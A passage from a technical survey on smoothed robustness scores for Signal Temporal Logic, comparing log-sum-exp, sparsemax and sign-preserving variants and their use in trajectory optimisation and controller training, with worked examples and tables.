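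The induction fails at negation. Malik's language allows "not" in front of any formula, which the compiler implements by negating the smoothed value. Malik describes this step as exact in the proof, but it is exact only for predicates. Suppose A and B each have a margin of 0.05. At β = 3, the value Malik uses in a case study, the smoothed value of "A and B" is $0.05 - \log(2)/3 = -0.181$. The smoothed value of "not (A and B)" is therefore +0.181, which exceeds its exact robustness of −0.05.

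The compiler first rewrites formulas into a normal form, but this step works only on the Boolean structure above the temporal operators, so a negation can remain inside "always" or "eventually". If every negation were pushed down to the predicates before smoothing, none could raise the smoothed score above the true robustness.

Exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two formulas holds, contains a hidden negation and fails too. The compiler smooths only the maximum of the two values and drops the condition that the formulas must not both hold. If both have a robustness of 1, the compiled score is 1, but the exact robustness is −1. For the weighted inclusive "or", the compiler takes a weighted average of the exponentials. That version is sound but isn't strictly a lower bound, because the exact robustness multiplies each value by its weight and the smoothed score doesn't. With two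 values of −0.1 and weights of 2, the exact robustness is −0.2 and the compiled score is −0.1.

None of this affects Malik's case study, in which a robot visits three places among six obstacles, because its specification contains no negated compound formulas and no "or" of either kind.

### Sparsemax

The gradient of the shifted score has a weakness it shares with plain log-sum-exp: over a long horizon, the weight on a violation can fade towards zero. Damera and colleagues designed a lower bound that prevents this. They start from the fact that the maximum of $m$ entries is also the largest weighted average of them,

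$$\max(z) = \max_{p} \sum_i p_i z_i,$$

where the weights $p_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The best choice puts all the weight on the largest entry, which is why the gradient jumps when another entry overtakes it. Subtracting a quadratic penalty makes it worthwhile to spread the weight a little:

$$M_\gamma(z) = \max_{p}\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

A larger γ smooths more, so γ plays the part of the temperature. The optimal weights are

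$$p_i = \frac{\max(z_i - \theta,\, 0)}{\gamma},$$

with the threshold θ set so that they sum to 1. This map from entries to weights is called sparsemax. The weights are also the gradient of $M_\gamma$, so an entry at or below the threshold has a derivative of exactly zero. To find θ, one can sort the entries and include them from the top until the next one would fall below the threshold.

For z = (1.0, 0.8, −0.5) and γ = 0.5, suppose that only the first two entries lie above θ. Then (1.0 − θ) + (0.8 − θ) = 0.5, so θ = 0.65. The third entry is below this, as assumed, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At β = 5, log-sum-exp still gives the third entry a weight of 0.0004. A weight this small hardly matters for one sample, but the total can matter when thousands of samples each have one.

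The penalty is largest, $\gamma/2$, when one entry has all the weight, and smallest, $\gamma/(2m)$, when all the weights are equal. It follows that $M_\gamma(z)$ lies between $\max(z) - \gamma/2$ and $\max(z) - \gamma/(2m)$. Shifting by these constants gives the two lower bounds

$$Q^+(z) = M_\gamma(z) + \frac{\gamma}{2m}, \qquad Q^-(z) = -M_\gamma(-z) - \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

for the maximum and the minimum. In the example, $Q^+$ is 0.795 + 0.083 = 0.878, compared with a true maximum of 1.0. Both functions err by at most $\frac{\gamma}{2}(1 - 1/m)$, which stays below $\gamma/2$ for any number of samples.

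| | Gilpin's score | Shifted log-sum-exp | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error at a minimum | $\log(m)/\beta$ | $\log(m)/\beta$ | $\frac{\gamma}{2}(1-1/m)$ |
| Largest error at a maximum | $W\big((m-1)/e\big)/\beta$ | $\log(m)/\beta$ | $\frac{\gamma}{2}(1-1/m)$ |
| Monotone | no | yes | yes |
| Weight on samples far from the extremum | small | small | zero |

Now suppose that $k$ entries of a maximum exceed all the others by at least Δ. Damera and colleagues prove that they receive at least

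$$\min\Big(1, \frac{k\Delta}{\gamma}\Big)$$

of the gradient, however many other entries there are. Let $c$ be the smallest of the $k$ entries. If $c$ is at most Δ above the threshold, all the other entries are at or below the threshold and get nothing. Otherwise each of the $k$ entries is more than Δ above it and has a weight of more than $\Delta/\gamma$. The same holds at a minimum, with the $k$ lowest entries.

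This can be checked by hand in the robot arm example. The arm waits with a margin of 0.025 from the zone reserved for the person. At each of the 18 or 19 samples inside the zone, the margin is zero or less, so the differences from the waiting margin add up to at least 18 · 0.025 = 0.45. This exceeds γ, which is about 0.40 for an allowance of 0.2, so the waiting samples are beyond the threshold and have no weight, whether the arm waits for six seconds or an hour. This agrees with the weight of 1 that Damera and colleagues measured.

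Sparsemax has this advantage only when several samples violate the formula together. When only one sample violates it, log-sum-exp can do better. For example, if the allowance is 0.2 and one of 1,000 samples violates the formula, with a value 0.25 below the rest, sparsemax puts 62% of the gradient on that sample and log-sum-exp puts 85%.

With sparsemax, a sample beyond the threshold has no effect on the gradient, even when it is about to become critical. In a nested formula, a zero weight at an inner node also removes the sample from the gradient at every node above. The gradient has a kink wherever a sample crosses the threshold, so sparsemax lacks the well-behaved second derivatives needed for the convergence guarantees that Pant and colleagues wanted from smoothing. For the same allowance, though, its gradient changes more gently than that of log-sum-exp. With 51 samples, the limit on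 the rate of change is four times lower.

### Repairing a violation with a robot arm

Damera and colleagues tested whether the gradient weight matters in practice. They started from arm movements that intruded 1 or 2 centimetres into the person's zone, which gives an exact robustness of −0.05 or −0.10. They then optimised the motor torques for 100 updates, seeking the least effort for which each smoothed requirement is at least zero. They repeated this for 16 combinations of pick and handover locations and three task lengths. The table gives the median number of updates until the exact robustness was nonnegative, with the 40-second task in the last column.

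| Score | Exact robustness at the start | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | Exact robustness after 100 updates, median (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted log-sum-exp | −0.05 | 4.5 | 10 | 17 | 0.097 (0.06) |
| Shifted log-sum-exp | −0.10 | 6 | 11 | 19.5 | 0.083 (0.04) |
| Sparsemax | −0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.172 (0.16) |
| Sparsemax | −0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.166 (0.15) |

With sparsemax the repair took one or two updates at every task length. With the shifted score it took longer as the wait grew.

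The solver doesn't detect these early successes because it evaluates only the smoothed constraints. Sparsemax needed a median of 10 to 20 updates to meet those constraints and the shifted score needed 12.5 to 29, a much smaller difference. In 3 of the 32 sparsemax runs at 40 seconds, the trajectory never met the solver's constraint. Yet the lowest exact robustness among all 32 was 0.15 after 100 updates, so a user who relied on the solver's check would have discarded three trajectories that satisfied the specification.

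Two features of the experiment limit what one can conclude from it. First, the solver takes steps along the gradient, and Damera and colleagues claim the faster repair only for such first-order methods. A solver that also uses curvature may depend less on how the gradient divides its weight. Second, they gave both scores the same allowance of 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show how the shifted log-sum-exp score would have done with its best setting. With an allowance below the gap of 0.075, it would have kept most of its weight on the violation and been less conservative, though its gradient would have been less smooth. On the other hand, sparsemax lay further below the exact robustness on the starting trajectories, by 0.17 against 0.13, so matching the actual errors would have required a larger allowance for log-sum-exp, which would have put even less weight on the violation.

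### What a lower bound rejects

When a solver minimises effort subject to a score of at least zero, it tends to stop where the score is close to zero, so the exact robustness is about equal to the score's error. This explains the arm's final margins, and the same thing happens with the unicycle. With an allowance of 0.1 metres per node, the unicycle's path stayed 4.5 centimetres outside the red disc under the shifted score and 8.7 centimetres under sparsemax, although the problem did not require any clearance. Extra clearance took little extra effort. When Damera and colleagues required a score of 0.2, the paths found with the two lower bounds took 1% and 4% more effort than the path found with the plain log-sum-exp score, which fell short of the required 0.2 metres.

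A tight space, such as the narrow tunnel in Gilpin and colleagues' example, may not have room for the extra clearance. At β = 10 their solver found a path through it. They found no path with the arithmetic-geometric mean, probably because the optimiser got stuck. Conservatism can't be the reason, because that score is positive on every satisfying trajectory.

The choice of lower bound affects which paths through a tunnel are accepted. If a robot stays 0.1 metres from both walls over 100 samples, the log-sum-exp minimum accepts its path only when β is at least 53, or at least 60 if the sampling rate doubles. Sparsemax with γ = 0.2 accepts the path at either rate, because its error is always below 0.1.

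Log-sum-exp is more accurate when a long route includes a short tunnel. Suppose 20 of 500 clearances are 0.1 metres and the others are at least a metre, with an allowance of 0.2 for both functions. Log-sum-exp underestimates the minimum by 0.096, which leaves a score just above zero. Sparsemax underestimates it by 0.19 and gives −0.09, so the solver would reject the path. The sparsemax error depends almost entirely on how many samples tie at the minimum, and 20 ties bring it to 95% of the allowance. The log-sum-exp error also depends on the share of samples that tie.

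Some of the conservatism is avoidable. A conjunction at the top of a specification doesn't need smoothing, because the solver can treat each part as a separate constraint. Damera and colleagues and Malik both do this, which removes one node's error from every path through the formula. A solver that finds no satisfying trajectory can also try again with a higher β or a lower γ. Welikala and colleagues stress that Gilpin's score is sound whatever its parameters, and the same is true of the shifted score and sparsemax. A positive score therefore proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula, even if the smoothing is coarse. A negative score may only mean that the smoothing is still too coarse.

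## Scores that keep the sign of the true robustness

Several designs produce a score with the same sign as the exact robustness but allow its magnitude to differ. This avoids both false successes and the false rejections that a lower bound can cause.

A score keeps the sign of the exact robustness if every node in the formula keeps its sign. The replacement for a minimum must be positive when all its inputs are positive, negative when at least one is negative, and zero when the true minimum is zero. The replacement for a maximum must likewise match the sign of the true maximum. By induction from the leaves, the score at the root then has the same sign as the exact robustness. Negation swaps the two signs, so these scores don't need the rewriting into negation normal form that lower bounds need. For soundness alone, a weaker condition is enough once "not" appears only before predicates: the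 replacement for a minimum can be positive only if all its inputs are, and the replacement for a maximum only if at least one input is.

### Switching between two means

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, look at the signs of the operands first and then choose the formula. They scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. A conjunction of margins $a_1, \dots, a_m$ scores

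$$\begin{cases}\Big(\prod_i (1+a_i)\Big)^{1/m} - 1 & \text{if all } a_i > 0,\\[4pt] \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(a_i, 0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the upper line every factor exceeds 1, so the result is positive. In the lower line only the violated requirements contribute, so satisfied ones can't cancel them. "Or" uses the same formulas with the signs reversed. "Always" applies the "and" formulas to the samples in a window, and "eventually" applies the "or" formulas. The paper leaves out "until".

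Mehdipour and colleagues wanted a score that rewards satisfying a requirement by a larger margin and at more time steps, and every operand on the relevant side of zero affects their score. However, the score jumps where the formula switches. Suppose nine of ten requirements have a margin of 0.5 and the tenth rises through zero. Just below zero the score is almost 0, and just above it is $1.5^{0.9} - 1 = 0.44$. The derivative on either side does not reflect this jump.

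Varnai and Dimarogonas write the lower line of the formula with $\max(a_i, 0)$ instead of $\min(a_i, 0)$, which would give violated conjunctions nonnegative scores. Implementations should use the 2019 formula.

### A continuously differentiable version

The generalised mean of order $p$ of nonnegative numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$ is $\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i^p\big)^{1/p}$. It is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, tends to the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0, and tends to the maximum as $p$ grows. A sign-preserving conjunction can use the geometric mean of the margins when all are positive, and minus a generalised mean of the violations otherwise. This removes the jump, because a geometric mean goes to zero when any of its entries does, but its slope becomes infinite at that point.

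Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, repair the slope with a small constant $\varepsilon > 0$. They call the result D-GMSR. With equal weights, a conjunction scores

$$\begin{cases}\Big(\varepsilon^m + \prod_i a_i^2\Big)^{\frac{1}{2m}} - \sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if all } a_i \ge 0,\\[6pt] \sqrt{\varepsilon} - \Big(\varepsilon^p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(a_i,0)^{2p}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2p}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

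Both lines are zero when the smallest margin is zero, and squaring the margins makes their derivatives zero there too, so the lines join without a kink. The score is continuously differentiable and has the right sign for every $\varepsilon$. The full version also accepts integer weights that express priorities. The score for "or" is again the mirror image of the score for "and", and the score for "until" is built by nesting the two.

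The join is smooth only at a very small scale. Uzun and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ in their illustrations. At that value, for two requirements with margins $a$ and 1, the slope with respect to $a$ is zero at $a = 0$, rises to about 3,100 at $a = 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ and has dropped to 5 by $a = 0.01$. For steps of any practical size, the join is still a kink. Convergence guarantees for smooth problems hold here, but they usually depend on how fast the gradient can change, so they may be very weak. The second derivative jumps at the boundary, so the score also lacks the smoothness that Pant and colleagues wanted for sequential quadratic programming.

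Long windows cause numerical underflow. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the term $\varepsilon^m$ rounds to zero beyond 40 samples in double precision and beyond five in single precision. The product of squares can also round to zero. If a robot keeps a clearance of 1 centimetre for 100 samples, the product is $10^{-400}$. A direct implementation rounds this to zero and gives a score of −0.0001, even though the trajectory satisfies the formula. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying avoids this.

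Unlike with log-sum-exp, only the violating samples in a violated "always" have a nonzero derivative, so they hold all the gradient weight however long the horizon is. The gradient itself still shrinks as the horizon grows if the number of violations stays fixed. With $p = 1$ and $k$ equally deep violations among $m$ samples, the derivatives add up to about $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 0.067 for 18 violations among 4,000 samples. In an "eventually" that doesn't yet hold, every sample gets weight in inverse proportion to its distance from satisfying the condition.

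Uzun and colleagues show why that can matter with an example. A vehicle moves from (0, 0) to (8, 0) through nine points, at most 1.5 units apart, and one of the points has to lie in a disc. On the initial path, the second point is closest to the disc but can't reach it, because it has to stay within 1.5 units of the first point, which is fixed at the origin. With the softmax-weighted mean at β = 25, nearly all the gradient fell on that second point and the optimised path missed the disc. With D-GMSR, all the points received some of the gradient and another one reached the disc.

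This covers only one starting path and one β. A lower β would have spread the weight across more points, but the softmax-weighted mean would then push points that score far below the best one away from the disc.

### What a conjunction can't have at once

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no conjunction can be sign-preserving, idempotent and smooth everywhere. A conjunction is idempotent if it scores $a$ whenever all its operands equal $a$.

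Two operands are enough for the proof. Let $A(a, b)$ be the score of their conjunction. When $b > 0$, the score changes sign as $a$ does, so $A(0, b) = 0$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is therefore zero at the origin, and by symmetry so is the derivative with respect to $a$. Since $A$ is smooth, $A(a, a)$ has zero slope at $a = 0$, so it can't equal $a$ near the origin.

D-GMSR gives up idempotence. Two margins of $10^{-5}$ should score $10^{-5}$, but at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ they score $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Varnai and Dimarogonas keep idempotence and ask for smoothness only where a single operand is smallest. Let $a_{\min}$ be the smallest margin and $r_i = (a_i - a_{\min})/|a_{\min}|$ the relative distance of margin $i$ above it. Their score is

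$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_i a_i\, e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} & \text{if } a_{\min} > 0,\\[10pt] a_{\min}\,\dfrac{\sum_i e^{-r_i} e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} & \text{if } a_{\min} < 0,\end{cases}$$

and zero if $a_{\min} = 0$. The parameter ν brings the score closer to the true minimum as it grows. The upper line averages positive numbers. In the lower line, the factor $e^{-r_i}$ replaces each margin by a negative number, so that satisfied requirements can't make the average positive.

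The upper line is the softmax-weighted minimum with sharpness $\beta = \nu/a_{\min}$, so the sharpness rises without limit as the robot gets closer to violating the formula, and the error shrinks in proportion to the margin. The bound that doesn't depend on the spread also applies here, so over 51 entries at ν = 3, the score is at most 1.72 times the true minimum.

The table gives values for a conjunction of three requirements, with $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ for D-GMSR and ν = 3 for the last column.

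| Margins | Exact | Mehdipour and colleagues | D-GMSR | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.330 | 0.219 |
| 0.001, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| −0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.067 | −0.115 | −0.200 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.100 | −0.129 | −0.186 |

Every score has the correct sign. But in the last column, raising the second margin from −0.1 to 0.3 lowers the score from −0.186 to −0.200, even though it turns a violated requirement into a satisfied one. The same happens with positive scores in the first row, where raising the second margin from 0.3 to 0.35 lowers the score from 0.219 to 0.215.

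No choice of ν makes the score monotone, nor would any other formula with the same properties. Varnai and Dimarogonas require that when all margins are equal, increasing one raises the score above their common value. Their other requirements imply that the score approaches the smallest margin as all the others go to infinity. The score can therefore rise and then fall back even though no margin has decreased.

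The scores were tested on a robot that learns to visit each of two small discs at least once every 4 seconds. Each setting had 25 runs, and in some of them a feedback controller guided the exploration. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Mehdipour and colleagues | 48 | 28 | 92 |
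| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60 | 100 | 100 |

In successful runs, their score led to satisfaction 20 to 25% sooner than the exact robustness. Without guidance, however, fewer runs succeeded (15 against 21), so the speed comparison there leaves out more failures. They suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it rewards improvements too generously, which drew the learner towards a route the robot is too slow to complete, and because the learning method handles jumps poorly. They tested one simple task and call the results preliminary.

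### The sign is not a margin

Suppose a robot passes 1 centimetre from an obstacle at one of 100 samples and is 1 metre away at the other 99. The exact robustness of "always clear" is 0.01. D-GMSR gives 0.955, and the arithmetic-geometric mean gives 0.986 if its margin is scaled so that one unit is a metre. A second path that keeps half a metre of clearance throughout scores 0.5 under both, so maximising either score would favour the path that nearly hits the obstacle.

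Raising $p$ in D-GMSR doesn't help, because $p$ affects only violated conjunctions and satisfied disjunctions. The score of a satisfied conjunction is always roughly the geometric mean of its margins. Varnai and Dimarogonas's score is 0.010 for the first path, so a sign-preserving score can stay close to the margin if its sharpness adapts.

Violations can also look small. If the robot is 1 centimetre inside the obstacle at one of the 100 samples and clear of it at the rest, the D-GMSR score is −0.0009 and the arithmetic-geometric mean score is −0.0001. Numerical solvers accept constraint violations within a tolerance, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept this trajectory under either score.

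A designer who needs 30 centimetres of clearance should subtract 0.3 from the clearance inside the predicate rather than demand a score of 0.3. The sign of the score then shows whether the robot keeps that distance. The subtraction also leaves room for the solver's tolerance.

### Sparse softmax

Networks that learn STL formulas to classify signals need the right sign more than the right size, since the sign decides the class. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* proposes a function for this called sparse softmax, which Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, use again for the temporal operators of a larger network. It rescales the margins before computing softmax weights. If $M$ is the absolute value of the largest entry, the weights and the score are

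$$q_i = \frac{e^{\beta h a_i / M}}{\sum_j e^{\beta h a_j / M}}, \qquad \sum_i q_i a_i,$$

where $h > 0$ is a second parameter. (If the largest entry is zero, $M$ is set to 1.) A positive maximum becomes exactly $h$ after rescaling, however small it was. The function keeps the sign of the maximum of $m$ entries if

$$h e^{\beta h} > \frac{m-1}{e\beta}.$$

Only the case of a positive maximum needs a proof, because an average of entries that are all zero or negative can't be positive. The score has the sign of $\sum_i x_i e^{\beta x_i}$, where the $x_i$ are the rescaled entries. The largest entry contributes $h e^{\beta h}$, and each of the others contributes at least $-1/(e\beta)$, the minimum of $x e^{\beta x}$. The condition makes $h e^{\beta h}$ greater than $(m-1)/(e\beta)$, so the sum is positive.

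Multiplying both sides by β shows that the condition depends only on the product βh, which must exceed $W\big((m-1)/e\big)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function. This bound is 0.72 for 5 entries, 2.6 for 100 and about 4.4 for 1,000, so fixing βh at 5 is enough for most windows. Sparse softmax is the softmax-weighted mean with a sharpness of βh/M, the same adaptation that Varnai and Dimarogonas use for satisfied conjunctions.

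In the worked example from 2022, the formula is "eventually $s > 1$" over four samples with margins 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The exact robustness is 0.1. The ordinary softmax-weighted mean at β = 1 gives −0.202, because the samples at −1 and −2 still have about a fifth of the weight. Sparse softmax with β = h = 1 computes its weights from the margins multiplied by ten, and gives 0.073. Li and colleagues change the second margin to −0.1 and get −0.246 with the ordinary softmax and 0.076 with sparse softmax.

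The printed formula has a discontinuity that neither example shows. The software sets the margins of samples outside the time window to zero before taking the largest entry. When all margins inside the window are negative, the largest entry is one of these zeros, so $M$ becomes 1 and the rescaling disappears. In the 2024 example, the score approaches zero as the margin of 0.1 falls toward zero, then drops to −0.303 when the margin is just below zero. The sign is right on both sides, but a training loss based on this score would jump. Taking the maximum only over the samples in the window would remove the jump.

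Sparse softmax is unrelated to sparsemax, despite the similar names. All its weights are positive, although two are so small that the 2024 example shows them as 0. The 2022 example gives the corresponding weights as about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$. Sparsemax gives weights of exactly zero, but its shifted version is a lower bound and doesn't keep the sign. For the margins 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2 with γ = 0.5, sparsemax puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the first two samples and none on the others, and the lower bound is −0.04 even though the largest margin is 0.1.

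For "and" and "or", TLINet uses another function, which also learns which subformulas belong in the formula. Each subformula has a probability of inclusion, and the score is the expected maximum over random inclusions. The score has the right sign once all probabilities reach 0 or 1, and a penalty in the loss pushes them there. Before that, the sign can be wrong. For example, two subformulas with robustness 0.1 and −0.5 and inclusion probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 have an expected maximum of $0.6 \cdot 0.1 - 0.4 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = -0.12$. But rounding the probabilities includes both subformulas, and the resulting "or" holds with robustness 0.1.

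### Adding variables instead of smoothing

Han and colleagues get rid of the kinks without changing the score at all. They give every node $v$ of the evaluation graph its own variable $\rho_v$, which the solver chooses together with the trajectory, subject to smooth constraints:

| Node | Constraints |
|---|---|
| predicate | $g(x_t) \ge \rho_v$ |
| minimum | $\rho_u \ge \rho_v$ for every child $u$ |
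| maximum | $\sum_u \lambda_u \rho_u \ge \rho_v$, with weights $\lambda_u \ge 0$ that sum to 1 |

The variable at the root must be at least zero, and the solver can also maximise it. For a given trajectory, it can take any value up to the exact robustness, because the largest weighted average of a node's children is their maximum. The weights λ replace the binary variables used in mixed-integer programming and can take any value between 0 and 1.

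The five-sample task gains 11 robustness variables and three weights. In general, the number of extra variables and constraints grows linearly with the size of the evaluation graph, and merging adjacent nodes of the same type reduces it.

The problem stays difficult because $\lambda_u \rho_u$ is a product of two unknowns. Suppose the solver has put all the weight on an arrival with value 0.1. Another arrival has a true value of 0.4, but its variable is at −5. Raising that variable doesn't change the sum while its weight is zero, and moving weight to it lowers the sum while it is at −5. A gradient-based solver can stop there. Han and colleagues state that they can't guarantee that a solver finds the global optimum. They start their linear benchmarks from a reference trajectory, with all node variables at their exact values and all the weight on the best child, so the solver doesn't begin in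 this trap.

Which method is faster depends on the problem. In Gilpin and colleagues' scenario with doors, the exact method took 569 seconds for a horizon of 50 steps, while the method using their smoothed score took 10 seconds. At 75 steps, the exact method reached the 600-second limit and the smoothed one took 48 seconds. On the nonlinear example, the exact method was faster, taking 3 seconds compared with 11.

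The reformulation doesn't carry over directly to training a policy, which requires a function that takes any trajectory and returns a score with a gradient. The reformulation instead turns one trajectory problem into a larger one. Every trajectory in a training batch would need its own node variables and weights, and the optimiser would have to enforce thousands of constraints while updating the network. Solving for the extra variables separately for each trajectory gives the exact robustness again, including its kinks. The method could still produce good trajectories for a network to imitate, but the guarantee would then cover only those trajectories, not the network's own behaviour. Han and colleagues study only trajectory optimisation.

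### A machine-checked theorem about the limit

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, define a smoothed STL score in the proof assistant Isabelle, prove theorems about it, and let Isabelle generate the program code. Their score also handles signals with irregular sampling times. It uses log-sum-exp for pairs, at minima and maxima alike, with a smoothing parameter γ that equals the temperature 1/β. If $R_\gamma$ is the score, the soundness theorem states

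$$\lim_{\gamma \to 0} R_\gamma > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the signal satisfies the formula}, \qquad \lim_{\gamma \to 0} R_\gamma < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it violates the formula}.$$

This theorem applies only in the limit where the smoothing disappears. Training uses a fixed γ > 0, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that the smoothed score has the same sign as the true robustness. A second theorem, which holds at every γ > 0, states that the generated derivative is the correct derivative of the smoothed score.

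In GradSTL, even a formula made only of "always" and "and" can produce a false success because of how the score handles time windows. For "always", each sample before the last contributes the smooth maximum of its margin and $x$, the time left until the window opens. A sample before the window counts as satisfied because $x$ is positive. But a sample at the opening has $x = 0$, so it contributes at least zero even if it violates the condition.

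Suppose a robot's clearance is −0.05 metres at one sample and 1 metre at the next, one second later, and the window covers both. At γ = 0.1 the first sample contributes $0.1 \log(1 + e^{-0.5}) = 0.047$, and the score of "always clear" is also +0.047, although the robot starts inside the obstacle. As γ goes to 0, the score tends to 0 instead of the true robustness of −0.05, and the theorem doesn't cover a limit of zero. Chevallier and colleagues treat a robustness of exactly zero as undecided.

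One case study optimises the path of a medical robot that must fetch medicine, bring it to a patient and return to its dock without touching the furniture. After 500 optimisation steps, the path met the specification.

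## Training controllers on a smoothed score

Training adjusts the weights of a controller, usually a neural network, whereas a trajectory optimiser adjusts the controls of a single trajectory. The controller has to choose good controls from many starting points, including some not used in training. Each update simulates a batch of trajectories, averages their losses and changes the weights slightly.

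### One update by backpropagation

A controller with a single weight, θ, is enough to show every stage of training. Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from its goal on a straight line and at each step moves towards it by θ times the remaining distance. Before training, θ is 0.3. The robot must be within 0.2 metres of the goal at some step from 1 to 3, and none of its first three moves may be longer than 0.6 metres.

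The update begins with a rollout, a simulation of the robot under the current controller. The remaining distances are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343 metres. These give the margins in the table and an exact robustness of −0.143. With log-sum-exp at β = 10, the smoothed score is −0.122. If the target is 0.02, the loss max(0, 0.02 − score) is 0.142.

Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the score with respect to θ. The evaluation graph gives the derivative of the score with respect to each margin, and the robot model gives the derivative of each margin with respect to θ.

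| Margin | Value | Derivative of the score | Change per unit of θ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal, step 1 | −0.500 | 0.022 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| goal, step 2 | −0.290 | 0.178 | 1.40 | 0.250 |
| goal, step 3 | −0.143 | 0.776 | 1.47 | 1.141 |
| move length, step 0 | 0.300 | 0.015 | −1.00 | −0.015 |
| move length, step 1 | 0.390 | 0.006 | −0.40 | −0.002 |
| move length, step 2 | 0.453 | 0.003 | −0.07 | −0.000 |

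The products add up to 1.395, so a larger θ raises the score. With a step size of 0.05, θ rises to 0.37. A second update raises θ to 0.42, where the exact robustness is just above zero. The smoothed score is still below its target, so training continues.

The value 1.47 for the goal margin at step 3 is the sum of contributions from three moves. Raising θ lengthens the first move directly, but the robot then has less distance left, so its later moves are shorter. This multiplies the effect by 0.7 at each of the two remaining steps, leaving 0.49. The other two moves happen to contribute 0.49 each as well. In a longer rollout, 20 steps at 0.7 per step leave less than 0.1% of an early change. An early action can therefore have almost no gradient even if the smoothed score gives every sample a fair weight.

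*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) avoids part of this problem. Its network takes the initial state once and outputs the controls for the whole horizon of 10 to 25 steps, so the gradient passes through the model at every step but through the network only once. Meng and Fan train the network on 50,000 sampled initial states using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

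Meng and Fan's tasks also contain sudden switches, which the model has to make differentiable. For example, a robot's battery jumps to full when it reaches a charging station. They replace the switch with a blend of the two cases, weighted by a steep hyperbolic tangent. A robot exactly at the boundary then gets an equal mix of the two outcomes, which can't happen in reality. This error is in the simulated trajectory itself, so raising β doesn't reduce it.

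### Recurrent and masked evaluation

Each update has to evaluate the formula on every rollout in the batch. For a nested formula such as "eventually always goal", the software needs the value of "always goal" from every starting step. Leung and colleagues' toolbox, stlcg, computes these values one at a time, backwards through the signal. Like a recurrent neural network, it carries a hidden state, which stores the information needed for the current window. Each step depends on the previous result, so a graphics processor (GPU) can't compute the steps in parallel.

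*STLCG++* computes the score for all starting steps at once. It copies the signal into a two-dimensional array with one column per starting step. A mask then replaces every entry outside that column's time window with a very large negative number when taking a maximum, or a very large positive one when taking a minimum. A single operation then finds every column's maximum or minimum. The mask works like the attention masks in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

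The masked version applies the smooth function once to the whole window. The older toolbox folds in samples one at a time, which distorts the softmax-weighted mean the same way nested pairs do.

Near the end of a signal, the window extends past the last sample, and the user has to choose values to fill the gap. Repeating the last value assumes that the robot stays at its last position. Filling with a large negative number makes an "eventually" formula fail if its window contains no real samples. The worked example in *STLCG++* gives this failing value for the last three starting steps, but by the procedure the paper describes, only the last of them has a window with no real samples.

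The speed comparison used six formulas, signals of up to 512 steps and batches of eight. The table shows how much median computation time changed compared with the recurrent method, in PyTorch and in JAX, a similar library.

| | JAX | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, all six formulas | 91–98% less | 78–94% less |
| Ordinary processor, five formulas without "until" | 38–73% less | 54–83% less |
| Ordinary processor, "until" | 822% more | 88% less |

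On a GPU, evaluation was typically about 20 times faster. The evaluation time also stayed almost constant as the signals grew, except for the "until" operator.

"Until" needs a third dimension for the candidate arrival times. For one signal of 512 steps and a window that covers all of it, the array has about 268 million entries, which take up 1.1 gigabytes in single precision. *STLCG++* suggests that the way JAX allocates memory caused the slowdown. A loss needs only the value from the first step, so an "until" at the top of a formula could drop the dimension for starting steps, which would reduce the array to about half a million entries.

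### A reward without a derivative

Model-free reinforcement learning doesn't differentiate the score or the robot's dynamics. The simplest methods let the controller choose its actions at random from a distribution $\pi_\theta$ and use the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a rollout. The reward appears only as a number that multiplies the gradient of the controller's own probabilities. It can have kinks or jumps, or be 1 for success and 0 for failure.

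Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and adjusts the controller to raise this prediction. The critic is differentiable even if the reward isn't, though the critic may learn a smooth reward more easily.

Smoothing a reward changes how often a small improvement in behaviour affects the reward, which can help against shadowing. It also changes which trajectories score best, which can do harm if a violating trajectory then scores above a satisfying one. Whether a gradient exists does not depend on the smoothing.

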